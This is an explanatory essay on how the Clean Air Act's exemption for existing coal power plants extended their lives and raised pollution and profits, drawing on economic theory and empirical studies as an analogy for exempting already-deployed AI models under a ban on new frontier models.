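# Clean Air Act grandfathering of old power plants as a warning for AI bans

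## The Clean Air Act's exemption for existing power plants

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution in the United States. When Congress rewrote it in 1970, it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national emission limits for new industrial plants but exempted most existing plants, including coal-fired power stations. Lawmakers expected the old power stations to close before long, but many were still burning coal forty years later. A government that halted the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to decide what to do about the systems people already use, and the easy course would be to exempt them. If the history of US coal plants is a guide, the exempted systems would stay in use longer than they otherwise would, and their owners would profit from the absence of newer rivals.

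A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a deployed model is a trained model already available to users when a rule takes effect. Grandfathering means exempting existing things from a rule that applies to new ones. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to the Jim Crow era, when US states raised high barriers to voting and waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been an eligible voter, which in effect meant white citizens. Economists treat grandfathering as the extreme case of vintage-differentiated regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on when the regulated thing was built. Potts, in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, finds such rules in building codes, zoning, occupational licensing, tax reform and, most familiarly, car standards, which apply only to new cars. Coal plants are useful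 for studying the effects of these rules because public data on their operations are unusually rich.

### Sulfur dioxide and the cost of removing it

Most of the research on the exemption concerns sulfur dioxide, a gas that forms when the sulfur in coal burns. Coal is usually between 0.5 and 5 percent sulfur, and the American coal with the most sulfur comes from the Appalachian and Illinois basins. In 1990 coal-fired generation produced about 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide, 70 percent of the US total. Bialek and colleagues cite research linking even short exposures to asthma and bronchitis. Much of the harm occurs far from the plant, because the gas turns into fine particles as it drifts. *Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016) describes the usual path, from power plants in the Midwest and Southeast to the Northeast and eastern Canada, where the particles cause acid rain and haze. The particles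 are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and studies have found a strong correlation between their concentration in the air and the local daily death rate.

The owner of a coal plant can cut these emissions mainly by burning low-sulfur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas before it reaches the stack. Low-sulfur coal tends to be expensive because the deposits are inconveniently located for many plants. Scrubbers remove between 50 and 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide, depending on the type and how the operator runs them. They also use corrosive chemicals that wear on the plant, and they raise the fuel needed for each unit of electricity by around 2 percent.

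Estimates of the cost of pollution controls vary widely. According to EPA figures from 2003, a wet scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler had a capital cost of $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to operate. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) cites a study in which a full set of controls, including a scrubber, raised the cost of a new 600-megawatt plant from about $600 million to $750 million. In *Grandfathering Coal*, a panel discussion published by Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016), William Bumpers, a lawyer whose clients included owners of ageing coal plants, gave a figure of $500 million for an existing plant of the same size. That is about $830 per kilowatt of capacity for the old plant, against $250 for the new one. The two figures are ten years apart and do not cover the same equipment, so the ratio is only indicative, but nobody in this literature disputes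 that adding controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one.

### The limits on new plants

The 1970 Act created the New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), national emission limits for new or modified plants. EPA published the first set on December 23, 1971, in *Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources* (1971). Coal-fired boilers could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel. The limit applied to boilers that took in more than 250 million Btu an hour and on which construction or modification began after August 17, 1971, the day EPA had proposed the rule. Later accounts often give the size threshold as 73 megawatts, which refers to heat input. Because coal plants turn roughly a third of their heat into power, the threshold is equivalent to about 25 megawatts of electricity. The five units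 at the Port Washington station in Wisconsin, which started up between 1935 and 1950, each had a design capacity of 80 megawatts, so they were large enough to be covered but were exempt because of their age.

A company building a plant in the early 1970s could meet the limit of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu by choosing low-sulfur coal, and according to Potts, plants of that generation usually can. If a coal yields 12,000 Btu per pound, producing a million Btu takes about 83 pounds of it. At 3 percent sulfur, that coal contains 2.5 pounds of sulfur, which doubles in weight when it burns and becomes 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide, about four times the limit. At 0.7 percent sulfur, the same coal just complies.

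That option closed a few years later. In the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977*, which became law on August 7, the U.S. Congress made two changes that many accounts treat as one. It ordered EPA to base the performance standards on the best system of continuous emission reduction, and it added a permit programme.

EPA published the new performance standard, *Standards of Performance for Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* (1979), on June 11, 1979, and applied it to boilers whose construction began after September 18, 1978. According to EPA's *Electric Utility Steam Generating Units (Boilers)*, it covers utility boilers above the old heat threshold that were built to sell more than 25 megawatts, and more than a third of their potential output, to the grid. The sulfur rule for these boilers is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)*. It keeps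 the limit of 1.2 pounds and also requires the operator to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that the fuel would otherwise release, or 70 percent if what remains is below 0.60 pounds per million Btu. The plant burning coal with 0.7 percent sulfur, which had needed no equipment under the 1971 rule, now had to remove 70 percent of an already modest amount of sulfur dioxide, and in practice that required a scrubber.

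Under the permit programme, New Source Review (NSR), an owner needed a permit before building or modifying a large plant, and the terms depended on the local air. Where the air met federal quality standards, the plant had to use the best available control technology. Where it did not, the plant had to reach the lowest achievable emission rate, and the owner generally also had to obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other sources. Neither requirement could be weaker than the NSPS. The permit process was itself a burden, taking 496 days on average for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014, according to a count that Bialek and colleagues cite. These economists use "NSR" for both the scrubber rule and the permits. The two are legally separate, but combining them does little harm when the aim is to measure the total burden on new plants.

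For a large coal-fired utility boiler that nobody had modified, the federal sulfur limits under the NSPS came down to its date of birth.

| Construction began | Federal NSPS limit on sulfur dioxide | Usual means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| By August 17, 1971 | None | State limits only |
| August 18, 1971 to September 18, 1978 | 1.2 lb per million Btu | Low-sulfur coal |
| After September 18, 1978 | 1.2 lb per million Btu, plus 70 to 90 percent removal | Scrubber |

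An old plant was meant to lose its exemption if its owner made a physical or operational change that increased its emissions. In *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly*, a case about renovations at the Port Washington plant, Judge Cudahy (1990) wrote that Congress "did not permanently exempt existing plants". In practice, the modification rule proved hard to enforce.

### Why Congress spared the existing plants

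Cost is the best-documented reason for the exemption. A House committee wrote in 1977 that building controls into new plants would plainly be cheaper than retrofitting later, and Cudahy quotes the passage to explain why Congress left existing plants out. The committee was arguing for controls on new plants rather than against controls on old ones, but its point about cost applies to both. A limit that is worth its cost at a new plant may not be worth it at an old one whose designers left no room for a scrubber.

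Hsu reports that supporters of the exemption also argued in 1977 that suddenly changing the rules under which owners had invested would be unfair to them and would discourage future investment. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke respond that investors know laws change. Society does not compensate investors when demand falls or technology advances, they write, so it is unclear why the state should protect them from regulatory risk alone. They argue that higher retrofit costs may justify a weaker standard for old plants, or a delay, but not an exemption with no end date, because the advantage of running an uncontrolled plant shrinks as the equipment wears out and controls get cheaper.

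Existing plants also have more political support than unbuilt ones, because they have owners, workers and lobbyists. Bumpers told the Revesz and colleagues panel that forcing controls on every major polluter in 1970 would have been politically impossible. Lienke replied that the Clean Water Act of 1972 set federal standards for existing polluters that were lenient at first and stricter some years later. That example shows that Congress in that period could regulate old facilities directly, but not that it had the votes to do so for air pollution.

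In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed national emission standards for existing as well as new plants. The proposal failed largely because of Senator Edmund Muskie, who later led the work on the 1970 Act. He objected that uniform limits would leave the most polluted places unhealthy, and that limits tied to available technology would give industry little reason to invent better technology.

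Oren builds on this history to dispute the usual story altogether. He argues that Congress in 1970 wanted to regulate pollution by the harm it did. Every area would have to reach healthy air, and polluters would have to do whatever that required, feasible or not. National standards for new plants were the exception, meant to stop regions with clean air from luring new factories away from regions that had to be strict. Existing plants had already been built, so this reason did not apply to them. The Senate committee supports this reading in its 1970 report, where it wrote that existing sources "should meet the standard of the law or be closed down". On Oren's account, Congress never meant to let the old plants pollute until they wore out, and expected the requirement for healthy air in every area to control them.

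Good evidence still shows that people expected the old plants to retire soon. Planners at the time put a coal plant's useful life at about 30 years, and Revesz says Congress left existing plants alone partly because many were near the end of their lives. At a hearing on NSR, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal-fired power plants then more than 20 years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years", or by the late 1990s at the latest. The forecast was weak because owners had chosen a 30-year life when a replacement plant needed no scrubber, and the law under discussion was about to make replacement more expensive. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 working paper, estimate that the exemption made a boiler markedly less likely to retire in any given year.

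### What still applied to exempt plants

Exempt plants were still subject to regulation through the states, the other route that Oren describes. EPA set National Ambient Air Quality Standards, which are ceilings on the concentration of common pollutants, such as sulfur dioxide, in outdoor air. Each state then had to write a plan to bring its air below the ceilings, within three years for the standards that protected health, and could impose limits on plants of any age to do so. For pollutants covered by neither these standards nor the rules on hazardous substances, a federal limit on new plants required the states to regulate existing ones too, but Congress let the states consider a plant's remaining useful life.

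Most states limited either the sulfur dioxide emitted per million Btu or the sulfur content of the coal. The details varied by boiler size and county, and some states wrote rules for individual plants. Bialek and colleagues, who compiled these rules back to 1970, find them generally more lenient than the federal requirements for new plants, but costly for old boilers in some states. The value of the exemption therefore depended on a plant's location.

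The plans did not deliver what Congress had expected. Lienke blames weak enforcement first. Many states set strict limits but did nothing when plants ignored them, and when a state did sue, the courts tended to extend the plant's deadline. Some owners met the standards by building taller stacks. Because the standards apply to air at ground level, a tall stack could bring the surrounding area into compliance while sending the same sulfur to the next state. Congress restricted the practice in 1977 but let existing stacks remain. That year it also barred plants in one state from causing violations in another, but EPA did not use this provision until 1996. In 2010, about 40 percent of Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one of the standards. This figure is a loose measure of the damage from old coal plants, since it counts every pollutant and every kind of source, and EPA had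 tightened the standards by then.

Bumpers draws a different lesson from the same facts. He argues that if the air quality standards protect health, a plant that does not contribute to a violation needs no scrubber, and that requiring controls on every plant in 1970 would have wasted a great deal of money. He is right that many uncontrolled plants caused no violation. His argument is weaker for sulfur dioxide than for pollutants that stay near their source, because the standards were poorly suited to addressing harm that crossed state lines. But the two sides are close on the central point. Revesz conceded to the panel that the exemption from the federal limits would not have mattered much if the states had made existing plants comply by the original deadlines. The exemption did harm in combination with the states' failure to enforce those deadlines.

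Federal rules extended to the old plants only gradually. The 1990 amendments brought them into the Acid Rain Program, a national market in sulfur dioxide permits. Rules on pollution crossing state lines followed, and then limits on mercury. Oren counts nearly half a century from the first standards to this fuller set of controls, and blames part of the delay on the need to accommodate plants that predate the 1970 Act.

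The Trump administration has exempted coal-fired plants from pollution limits so that they can stay open longer. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) points out that states must still meet federal air quality standards. Looser limits on coal plants can therefore mean much tighter limits on other sources, and downwind states may demand cuts from their upwind neighbours.

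## Why theory expects exempt plants to run longer and earn more

The owner of an ageing power plant has already paid to build it, so the decision to keep it depends on the cost of running and repairing it for another year. The yearly cost of a replacement includes both its running costs and a share of its construction cost, spread over the new plant's life. The old plant is worth keeping as long as it costs less per year than a new one. Old plants need more repairs as they age, so a replacement eventually becomes cheaper. A standard that applies only to new plants delays closure because it raises the cost of the replacement but not the cost of the old plant. Economists call this tendency to discourage replacement and keep old units running new source bias.

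### A worked example

Suppose an old plant makes one unit of output a year at a cost of 30, and this cost rises by 1 each year. A new plant of the same size costs 50 a year, including construction, or 65 if it must have a scrubber. Without a scrubber rule, the owner closes the old plant in year 20, when its cost reaches 50. With the rule, the owner waits until year 35, when its cost reaches 65. The rule doesn't change the old plant's costs, but it keeps the plant running for 15 more years by making the replacement more expensive.

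Suppose the old plant emits 5 units of pollution a year. A new one emits 3 without a scrubber, because its design is more modern, and 0.5 with one. From year 20 to year 35, the rule keeps the old plant running when a new plant without a scrubber would have replaced it, which adds 30 units of pollution. After year 35, the scrubbed plant emits 2.5 units a year less than the unscrubbed one would have, so it takes 12 more years to offset the extra 30.

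| | No rule | Scrubbers for new plants only |
|---|---|---|
| Full yearly cost of a replacement | 50 | 65 |
| Year in which the old plant closes | 20 | 35 |
| Market price, if new plants set it | 50 | 65 |
| Old plant's initial margin | 20 | 35 |
| Total pollution by year 35 | 145 | 175 |
| Total pollution by year 47 | 181 | 181 |

These invented numbers leave out interest, demolition and changes in demand, but the mechanism is standard investment theory. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a survey whose final version appeared in 2006, derives it for firms that buy identical machines, each of which costs more to maintain as it ages. A new machine is worth buying if its earnings over its life at least cover its price:

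∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

Here NR is the machine's yearly net revenue before maintenance, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, r is the interest rate, M is the purchase price and T is the age at which the firm retires it. Under perfect competition, firms keep buying machines until the two sides are equal, and they run each machine until maintenance uses up all its revenue, so that NR = C(T). A rule that raises M makes new machines unprofitable until NR rises too. The adjustment that raises the output price therefore also raises T, because an old machine with a higher NR can cover more maintenance before it becomes unprofitable.

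An owner can also spend more on upkeep than would otherwise make sense, and Stavins expects this to reinforce the effect. In the example, an overhaul that lowers the old plant's yearly cost by 5 would keep it competitive until year 40.

Theory also predicts that owners will run their old plants harder. Day to day, a utility first uses the plants that cost least to run, regardless of what they cost to build. Because a scrubber adds to running costs, a new plant with one can cost more to run than an old plant without one. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of New Source Review, gives both longer service and heavier use as reasons such a rule might increase pollution in the short run.

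### Gruenspecht's work on cars

The economist Howard Gruenspecht developed this theory in the early 1980s and applied it to cars, because federal emission standards covered only new ones. In his model, as Stavins describes it, an owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its value as scrap. If those values are $1,000 and $200, the owner will pay up to $800 for a repair. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used ones and bid up their price. If that raises the working car's value to $1,200, a $900 repair becomes worthwhile and the car stays on the road.

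In a 1982 article, Gruenspecht estimated how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combined this with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides added to the cost of a car. He calculated that the standards would reduce new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Compared with no new standards, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides would fall from the start. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three would be lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent below the baseline and hydrocarbons 15 percent below. Given the article's date, most of these figures are model projections, not measurements. Gruenspecht also modelled a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars and found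 that it would produce better results than either the new standards or no new standards.

The perverse period was short because cars wear out quickly. Stavins worries more about power plants and buildings, which deteriorate slowly, so the "short term" can be very long. In the power plant example, total pollution is higher with the rule than without it for 27 years.

Gruenspecht showed that a stricter standard for new units can produce more pollution than a weaker one for some time. Suppose the government in the example instead required a simpler device that added 5 to the cost of a new plant and cut its emissions from 3 to 2. The old plant would close in year 25, rather than year 35 under the scrubber rule. The delay in closing it would still add 10 units of pollution, which the new plant would offset by year 35. From year 25 until year 55, total pollution would be lower under this weaker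 standard than under the scrubber rule. A regulator who considered only new plants' emissions would choose the scrubber rule and miss its effect on old plants.

### Who gains from the higher price

An exemption can also raise the old plant's profits. In a competitive market with growing demand, the price settles at the full cost of a new plant, because no one would build one for less. In the example, the rule raises that price from 50 to 65, so the old plant's initial margin over its yearly cost rises from 20 to 35. The additional 15 is a scarcity rent, meaning extra profit that an owner earns because a rule limits competing supply. The original 20 is not, because the owner would have earned it without the rule and may need it to recover the cost of construction.

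Ignoring interest, the old plant's margins over its remaining life add up to 200 without the rule and about 610 with it. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes from the first 20 years, when the plant would have been running anyway. An exemption can therefore be very profitable even if it does little to delay closure.

The size of the rent depends on how the market sets prices. Many US utilities in the 1970s could not charge 65, because state commissions set their rates based on cost. Stavins notes that commissions typically let utilities pass compliance costs on to customers, which made owners less sensitive to those costs than they would be in an open market. Measuring how much rent owners have collected requires market data.

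The idea that firms can profit from pollution rules goes back to a 1975 article by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who wanted to explain why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's comment on the article, their answer was that the regulated firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

Stavins sets out the model behind this claim. Identical firms in an industry each face a pollution limit that they can meet only by producing less. Total output falls and the price rises, much as they would if the firms formed a cartel. Unless the limit is very severe, the new price is above every firm's average cost. In 1982 Maloney and McCormick extended the argument to firms that can also change their technology or materials. Those firms may still profit from a standard, depending on how strict it is and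 on other factors.

Under a tax of 6 per unit of pollution, the old plant in the example would have a starting yearly cost of 60, and a new plant would cost 68 a year with or without a scrubber. If new plants set the price, the old plant's initial margin would be 8 instead of 20, and it would close in year 8. Under the scrubber rule with an exemption, its initial margin is 35.

In Buchanan and Tullock's 1975 model, high profits attract new firms, whose output pushes the price back down. The profits last only if something keeps newcomers out, and Stavins argues that a stricter standard for new plants does this. He thinks this is one important reason such rules are so common. Exempt incumbents are in an even better position than the firms in the 1975 model because they do not have to meet the standard themselves.

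Huber, however, points out in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* that an industry's first choice is usually no regulation at all. Firms begin to press for an exemption once public opinion has made some kind of rule likely. The companies that own the existing plants will often build the next ones too, so they bear part of the cost of a strict standard for new plants. Stavins therefore expects firms with no plans to expand to gain the most.

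Politicians and campaigners can also have reasons to accept an exemption. Owners of other existing equipment have organised to defend it too, as in the 1960s, when California car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars. Huber adds that environmental groups have often accepted exemptions in order to get any rule passed.

The theory explains what happened after the 1970 exemption was created better than it explains how the exemption arose. Revesz told the Revesz and colleagues panel that once the exemption existed, owners had a huge incentive to spend money protecting it and, if possible, widening it. None of this shows that owners obtained the exemption to keep out competitors, and Oren's account of Congress's motives does not depend on their having done so.

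### A complete ban on new supply

The scrubber rule makes new plants expensive but leaves a ceiling on the price, because at 65 someone will build one. A ban on new plants removes that ceiling. Stavins mentions a complete ban on entry as the theoretical extreme of barriers to competition, and describes higher costs for newcomers as more politically feasible. Under a ban, the price depends only on how much buyers will pay for the remaining plants' output. If that is 100, the old plant's initial margin is 70 and its owner has reason to keep it running until year 70. No cleaner plant ever replaces it, so nothing offsets the pollution from its delayed retirement.

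A ban on new frontier AI models would be closer to this case than to the scrubber rule. But while existing plants have spare capacity, competition among their owners can hold the price down, so scarcity rents may not appear until demand grows or plants close. A ban also prevents pollution from new plants that would have added to supply instead of replacing old ones. In a fast-growing industry, it could therefore reduce total harm while extending the life of every existing unit.

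### The case for exempting what already exists

The legal scholar Steven Shavell makes an economic case for exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2007). He imagines a firm that built a factory five years ago with the scrubber that the law then required. A better and cheaper scrubber has since come onto the market, and anyone building a factory today should use it. But the firm would have to pay for the new scrubber and for removing the old one, and the only benefit would be the difference in performance between the two. If that difference is worth less than the cost of switching, society is better off letting the firm keep the old scrubber.

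In one numerical example from the published version of Shavell (2008), a firm's existing safety device holds the risk of a $900,000 accident at 7 percent. A new device costing $22,000 would reduce the risk to 4 percent, a benefit of $27,000, so the firm should switch. If switching also requires $8,000 of alterations, the total cost is $30,000 and an exemption is the better policy. If the firm is renovating anyway and the alterations would cost only $1,000, the total is $23,000 and the exemption should end.

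The argument gives only limited support to the exemption for old power plants. No federal rule had required plants built before August 1971 to install scrubbers, so most had no earlier investment in them to protect. Shavell accepts that when a firm has taken no precautions, new equipment brings its full benefit, not just an incremental one, and the case for an exemption then rests on the extra cost of retrofitting. That cost was real, but it does not justify exempting every old plant regardless of the harm it does.

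Shavell himself doubts that the exemption for power plants should have been open-ended, because the advantage of sparing a plant shrinks with time, as Revesz and Lienke also argue. He suggests a time limit, or requiring owners to produce evidence for continuing the exemption. He contrasts the plants with a house 30 feet from the road in a district where new houses must be 50 feet back. Moving the house will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly aesthetic, so a permanent exemption makes sense.

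He also criticises the rule that a plant loses its exemption only if a modification raises its emissions, because a renovation that leaves emissions unchanged may still be the cheapest time to install controls. Ending the exemption when renovation spending passes a set threshold would cover more renovations, but his model predicts that some owners would then keep their spending just below it. These difficulties arise because a regulator has to decide who should upgrade. If owners had to pay for all the harm they caused, through strict liability or a pollution tax, they would weigh the costs and benefits themselves and nobody would need an exemption.

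The fairness argument that supporters of the exemption made in 1977 is less about costs. Huber objects that protecting everyone who relied on the old rules would, taken to its limit, forbid any change in the law. The principle also provides no way to decide when reliance begins, or why a firm that has built a factory deserves protection and a firm that has only planned one does not. It rewards firms for meeting the legal minimum when they could have prepared for stricter rules. US courts have rarely been sympathetic to owners who claim that a regulation has in effect taken their property. In one sample Huber cites, owners won 9.8 percent of such claims.

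Shavell argues that if changes in the rules discourage investment, some of that discouragement may be useful. A firm that meets a standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so firms already tend to do too much of the harmful activity.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the high cost of retrofitting explains why governments exempt existing plants. But they argue that exemptions without significant limits create undesirable incentives and that fairness does not justify them. For example, firms that expect an exemption have less reason to prepare for regulation before it exists. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental and resource policy, also finds that exemptions remove the incentive to cut pollution early, but concludes that they are sometimes the only workable arrangement. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* examines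 markets in resources such as carbon and fish, where governments usually hand out rights according to past use. It finds that firms change how much they extract before the market opens because they expect those rights.

Shavell defends exemptions in principle and Nash and Revesz criticize them, but all three agree that the exemption for power plants needed limits. In the worked example, if the exemption ended in year 20 and a retrofit added 20 to the old plant's yearly cost, the plant would then cost 70 a year, against 65 for a new plant with a scrubber. The owner would replace it immediately. The owner would have had 20 years of protection, and the rule would not have delayed the plant's closure.

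### When the effect is small

New source bias is weak when compliance is cheap. If a scrubber added 2 to the cost of a new plant instead of 15, the old plant would close in year 22, compared with year 20 if scrubbers weren't required. The new plant would then make up for the 4 extra units of pollution from the delay in less than two years.

Fast wear has a similar effect. If the old plant's cost rose by 5 a year instead of 1, the scrubber rule would delay closure from year 4 to year 7, and the new plant would make up for the extra pollution in about two and a half years. This is why the problem was brief in Gruenspecht's projections for cars. The problem may have grown since then, because the average life of a car nearly doubled in the 25 years before Stavins wrote.

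Other rules on old units also reduce the bias, because the delay depends on the difference between what old and new plants must pay. If every plant in the example had to spend 15 on a scrubber, the old plant would close in year 20, as it would with no rule. Suppose instead that a milder state rule added 10 to the cost of any plant without a scrubber. The old plant would then close in year 20 without the federal rule and in year 25 with it, a delay of 5 years instead of 15. Bialek and colleagues find a smaller bias where state sulfur rules were strict.

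Delaying the replacement of old plants under the rule adds pollution only if new plants would have been cleaner even without it. Stavins cites a 1987 study by Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, which found that the fuel efficiency of coal plants improved through the 1960s but levelled off in the 1970s. Replacing an old plant with an unscrubbed new one may therefore have reduced pollution less in that decade than the example assumes. Coal plants did meet the other conditions under which theory predicts a strong effect. Scrubbers were expensive, boilers could last for decades, and many states did not enforce the limits they had set for old plants.

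## Statistical studies of plant lifetimes, use and emissions

More than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still in service in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. Even the youngest were then about 41 years old, well past the 30 years that planners had assumed. New source bias would keep old boilers running, but a utility that needs more power may also build a new plant and keep the old one, and boilers may have been sturdier than planners thought. Most importantly, the figure does not show how many boilers would have lasted if their owners had faced the same rules as builders of new plants. A boiler that survived to 2018 was also not necessarily uncontrolled, because many owners had by then switched to low-sulfur coal or installed scrubbers.

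Survival by date of construction is more suggestive. Among boilers that had not closed before 1985, the share still running in 2014 rises with each later decade of construction up to 1982, as expected, because newer boilers had less time to wear out. The share then dips slightly for boilers built from 1983 to 1992, most of which had to meet the 1977 rules. Boilers built from 1993 to 2002 survived only slightly more often than those built from 1973 to 1982, despite being 20 years younger. The cost of running a scrubber is an obvious possible explanation, but the pattern alone cannot separate its effect from those of other changes between those decades.

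Court records from a case against Duke Energy, a large US utility, show that it rebuilt some of its exempt plants when owners would normally have scrapped them. By the late 1980s these plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit. Decades of inflation may account for part of that ratio, and one company's decisions are weak evidence of how common such rebuilding was.

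### The 2025 estimate

Bialek and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to isolate the exemption's effect, using the sulfur rules that followed the 1977 amendments. They estimate that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 hours (48 days) to its yearly operation. They put the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year and call the calculation conservative.

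If the 60 percent reduction is relative to the rate without the exemption, then about 4 percent of these boilers would have retired each year without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. Of every 100 boilers running in 1977, 19 would have been left in 2018 at the higher rate and 52 at the lower one. The actual share, a little over 40 percent, lies between the two. This calculation is crude because real retirement rates change with a boiler's age and with fuel prices, but an effect of the estimated size would be large enough to explain much of the boilers' long survival.

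### Comparing old boilers with newer ones

In the data for their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues found that exempt boilers on average ran less than boilers under the new rules and were more likely to have retired, the opposite of what grandfathering would be expected to cause. Only the emission rate differed in the expected direction, with exempt boilers emitting more. But these simple averages don't account for exempt boilers being older and smaller, and such boilers tend to run less and close sooner whatever the law. In 2010 a boiler from 1955 was 55 years old and one from 1985 was 25, so more closures in the older group would be unsurprising.

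The working paper therefore uses regressions, which estimate the effect of the exemption while holding other factors constant. The economists assembled yearly federal records from 1985 to 2017 on 1,238 boilers at 429 plants. During that period, 542 of the boilers retired. Data on operating hours and emissions come from monitoring records that begin in 1995. The regressions account for each boiler's age and capacity, growth in the state's electricity demand and generating capacity, the price of gas relative to coal, and the price of sulfur permits. They also account for lasting differences between states and between types of owner, and for events that affected every boiler in a given year.

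Age is harder to account for than the other differences. It equals the current year minus the year of construction, so a study that holds both age and year constant can do little to separate the effect of the exemption from that of other differences between older and newer designs. The rules' staggered start dates help somewhat, because two boilers of the same age could differ in whether they were exempt. The rules covered large utility boilers from 1978, commercial and industrial boilers above 29 megawatts from 1984, and smaller ones from 1989.

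Owners had little opportunity to rush construction to win the exemption, because the cutoff for large utility boilers came about a year after Congress passed the amendments and a coal boiler takes years to plan. The economists could not confirm this directly because they lacked complete records of construction start dates. They asked state agencies, and in some cases the plants themselves, about utility boilers that started up between 1981 and 1988, whose status was unclear.

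Comparing boilers by their current status would understate how much the exemption helped them survive. An owner who modified a boiler could lose its exemption, and owners had most reason to modify the boilers with the most useful life left. The boilers that stayed exempt would then include many that nobody thought worth improving. Bialek and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying each boiler by its status when the rules took effect, or when it first ran, and ignoring later changes. Medical researchers similarly keep patients in the group to which a trial assigned them, even if some stop taking the drug.

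The result is the average effect of starting out exempt. Some owners later lost the exemption, some of them through the federal lawsuits that began in 1999, so keeping it permanently probably had a larger effect.

The economists also had to account for state sulfur rules, which affected how much the exemption was worth. To reconstruct these rules, they compared federal summaries from the 1970s with state codes from the 2000s and current state codes, and investigated the history wherever the sources differed. They left out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania because they could not reliably match those states' rules to individual plants. The omission matters because Ohio and Pennsylvania have long been major coal-burning states.

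The study has to control for the sulfur in a boiler's coal because it affects how much the owner must spend on pollution permits. But owners choose their coal partly with retirement in mind. An owner who expects to close an inefficient boiler soon will prefer low-sulfur coal to an expensive scrubber. Bialek and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a measure that predicts what a plant burns but that its owner cannot choose. As they explain in a 2022 presentation, they average the sulfur content of coal from every producing county, weighting each county by the inverse of its distance from the plant. For a plant 50 miles from coal with 3 percent sulfur and 500 miles from coal with 0.5 percent, the measure would be about 2.8 percent. It predicts actual use well because coal can cost more to transport than to buy.

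The instrument corrects only the coal variable. It does not make the exemption resemble a random experiment, and it barely changed the main results. For a small boiler with no other sulfur limits, the working paper's estimate of extra running time fell from about 2,570 hours a year without the instrument to 2,530 with it.

Bialek and colleagues also ran a more demanding test that compared boilers of similar age. When they restricted the sample to the 125 exempt and 291 covered boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. They suggest that errors in classifying boilers near the cutoff made the difference look smaller. Alternatively, part of the main estimate may have come from design differences that the controls missed. The researchers judged that too few boilers of similar age had closed for the comparison to be informative about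 retirement. The evidence that exempt boilers were used more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lasted longer.

The economists believe that any remaining bias makes their estimates too low, because newer boilers were more efficient and should have lasted longer for that reason alone. But the estimates could also be too high. The data begin in 1985, so they omit exempt boilers that closed soon after 1977, and those that remained may have been unusually durable. The working paper also assumes that the errors in one boiler's yearly records are independent of each other. Since a boiler's classification never changes, 30 records of one boiler provide much less information about the exemption than records of 30 boilers would, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

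### Longer life, heavier use and dirtier operation

An exemption can raise emissions by keeping old boilers open, by making them run more hours, or by letting them emit more in each hour. In a 2023 presentation, Bialek and colleagues combine the three effects in one equation, here in simplified notation:

ΔE = (Δh × N + ΔN × h) × (I₀ − I₁) + H × ΔI₀

ΔE is the extra pollution in a year. N is the number of exempt boilers, h is the average hours each one runs, and H is their total hours. I₀ and I₁ are the hourly emissions of exempt and new boilers, and each Δ is a change that the exemption causes. The first bracket is the additional hours that exempt boilers run, through heavier use (Δh) and delayed retirement (ΔN). Each additional hour adds pollution only to the extent that the old boiler is dirtier than the new one it displaces. The last term is the extra pollution from hours that the old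 boilers would have run anyway.

According to the 2022 estimates, the exemption added, on average, 787 hours of operation a year and 2.05 pounds of sulfur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour of operation. A 300-megawatt boiler that would have run 6,000 hours a year without the exemption would therefore emit about 1,845 more tons of sulfur dioxide in those hours. If the difference between old and new boilers is also 2.05 pounds, the extra 787 hours add about 242 tons. Delayed retirement adds less in any single year because few boilers would have closed that year, but the number of boilers kept open grows over time.

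In this illustration, most of the additional pollution comes from running without a scrubber and would occur even if the exemption had not extended any boiler's life. This matters for AI because the argument that an exempt model would stay in use longer depends on the exemption's effects on plant retirement and use, not on all the damage.

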